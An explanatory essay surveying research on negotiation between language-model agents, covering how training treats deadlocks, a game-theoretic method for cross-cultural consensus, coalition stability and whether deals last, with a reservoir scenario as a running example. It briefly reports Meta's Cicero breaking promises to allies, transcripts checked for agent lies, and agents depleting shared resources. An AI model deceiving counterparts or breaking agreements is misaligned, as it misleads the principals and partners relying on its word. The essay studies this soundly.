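If seven dialogues end in plans that score 4 and the eighth ends in deadlock and scores 0, the average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.3. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each successful dialogue about +0.4 and the deadlocked one about −2.6. Training then makes everything the model said in the deadlocked dialogue less likely, including any accurate statement of what its persona could not accept.

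The model may still learn to voice some disagreements, because a plan that addresses both sides' concerns may earn a higher score than a vague compromise, and raising an objection early can lead to a better plan. But the judge doesn't score how well the plan serves either persona. The researchers acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and they didn't measure how well the plans met both agents' objectives.

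In one example, a client tells a therapist that they committed a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposes guiding the client to confess voluntarily, which satisfies both personas if the client agrees. If the client refuses, the personas still have to decide whether to break confidentiality.

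A principal would want its agent to recognise when no deal is acceptable. Before letting models into PieArena, Zhu and colleagues tested them on a case in which the two sides' minimum demands were incompatible, and admitted only those that reliably walked away. Training could also include such cases and reward agents for ending the talks honestly. The trust would then have more reason to believe that any deal its agent signed was acceptable.

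### Consensus as an equilibrium

In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried to prevent one side from absorbing the other. They trained eight agents on survey answers from eight countries, including the United States, Iraq, China and Thailand. Pairs of agents then negotiated over 457 contentious topics.

Each agent began with guidelines expressing its culture's main positions, and each guideline came with a reason. The agent gave every guideline a weight, and the weights added up to 1. It scored possible guidelines by

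5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty

Consistency measures how closely a guideline resembles the agent's original position, acceptance measures how closely it resembles the other side's current guidelines, and novelty is higher when it says something new. All three are usually between 0 and 1. If a firm restatement with values of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 scored 6.9, and a softer proposal with values of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 scored 7.6, the agent would choose the softer proposal.

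The agents kept adding guidelines until neither could find one that improved its score. The researchers define consensus as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent can do better by changing only its own weights. In one case, both agents ended up giving the most weight to respect for sovereignty, at 0.62 and 0.61. They kept other values, such as human rights, at lower weights, so they could agree on a priority without merging their outlooks.

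The researchers compared this method with ordinary debate, where two agents argued until each endorsed the other's position. In debates between the American and Thai agents, the results moved towards the American starting position, which the researchers attribute to the Western bias that models acquire in training. Their method produced results roughly halfway between the two starting positions. Across seven pairs of countries, agents kept 56% of their original value positions with this method, compared with 50% in debate.

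The debate result is a warning for any agent whose principal holds a minority view. An agent trained to speak for the trust could drift towards whatever its underlying model treats as normal, and the others might think it had been persuaded. The proposed solution is less convincing as a model of lasting agreement. It measures how similar texts are, and by that measure "the state should intervene" is close to "the state should not intervene". It also assumes that each agent cares about being acceptable to the other. If the cooperative stopped caring what the trust thought, its best choice would change and the equilibrium would disappear. The researchers cite Rawls's overlapping consensus as their inspiration, but Rawls wanted each side to endorse the terms on moral grounds, and a high compromise score doesn't show that they do.

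### Which studies recorded reasons

Most of these studies collected the agents' reasons as well as their deals, but they used them in different ways.

| Study | What counted as agreement | Record of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | A final offer that met enough parties' minimum scores | Private calculations and plans |
| Berdoz and colleagues | The same number for every agent | Public explanations and private strategy notes |
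| Andric | Concessions or support in the final turns | A short explanation with each action, which didn't affect the result |
| Cosentino and colleagues | A contract above both sides' walk-away points | Reasoning at every turn, checked against the other side's real priorities |
| Anantaprayoon and colleagues | One plan that both agents accepted, according to a judge | The dialogue and a final justification |
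| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Weights that neither side could improve | A reason attached to each guideline |
| Zhu and colleagues | Matching contract terms from both sides | Full transcripts, which the researchers checked for lies |

Cosentino and colleagues knew what each side valued, so they could compare an agent's beliefs with the facts and its offers with its beliefs. Someone who saw only the contracts might have concluded that the sellers knew nothing about the buyers.

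### Whether the deals last

The negotiations in that table end when the agents agree or run out of time. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) comes closer to measuring stability. Its agents, which ran on GPT-4, Claude 3 or Llama 3, sorted themselves into groups to work on tasks. An arrangement counted as Nash-stable if no agent would prefer to move to another group or work alone.

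Across 2,400 trials, 42% of arrangements were stable under ordinary instructions. The figure rose to 58% when agents reasoned step by step, and to 73% when the instructions guided them to compare the possible groups. Thinking about the alternatives before joining a group therefore seems to make an agent less likely to want to leave it.

An arrangement can be stable even when nobody cooperates. In the researchers' formula, a group gains from its members' best skills but loses some of that gain to coordination, and the members share the result equally. In their example, two agents together get 0.10 each, and adding a third reduces this to 0.02 each. By the same formula, any of the three would get at least 0.30 alone, so the stable outcome is for nobody to cooperate.

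Guo and colleagues also show that an agreement might fail even when nothing has changed, because an agent may give different answers when it compares the same two groups twice. This risk adds up over many close decisions, just as the risk of a dispute adds up over many new cases. To be a reliable partner, an agent has to choose consistently, even if its choices aren't the best ones. The principals at the reservoir could easily check this by asking each agent several times whether it still accepts the deal.

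This kind of stability concerns whether an agent would like to leave now, not what it would do after a change in power or an unexpected event. Some evidence on the latter comes from Cicero, a program Meta introduced in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances that nobody can enforce. Cicero combined a language model with a planning system. The AI safety researcher Peter Park and colleagues later documented games in which it broke promises to its allies when the alliances no longer helped it to win. A party to a modus vivendi behaves the same way, though this isn't surprising in a program built to win.

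Cooperation over a shared resource can also break down gradually. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues reported simulations in which language model agents shared resources such as a fishing lake. The agents could discuss how much to take, but each then chose for itself. Most models used up the resource, and even the best preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. Those models are now old, and the agents could fail by miscalculating as well as by breaking their word.

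Markets provide only limited evidence. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from 2025, agents representing customers tended to accept the first offer they received. In Anthropic's Project Deal, copies of Claude traded real belongings on behalf of the company's employees. But a sale is over once the buyer has the goods, so it barely tests whether an agreement will hold, whereas the reservoir agents have to keep to their deal for months.

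Researchers could test this by continuing a scored negotiation after the agents sign. The usual game would count both acceptable reservoir deals as equal successes. But if the city then builds its pipeline, its minimum rises from 50 to 65. The first deal, with full irrigation and shared repair costs, still gives the city 70, but the second gives it only 60, so the city would want to reopen the second. A forecast of heavy rain could have a similar effect. If the forecast made holding the water worth 20 points less to the city and the cooperative, and their original minimums still applied, the first deal would give them 50 and 60, which is just enough, but the second would give each of them only 40.

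To test how the agents handle an unforeseen case, the researchers could add a fourth issue after the signing, such as whether to flush the river to stop a disease among the fish. The agents might settle it separately or reopen the issues they had already agreed on. Before signing, some agents should exchange only offers, and others should also explain their reasons. If the agents that explained their reasons kept more of their deals, that would be direct evidence that agreements last longer when agents know why the others accepted them.
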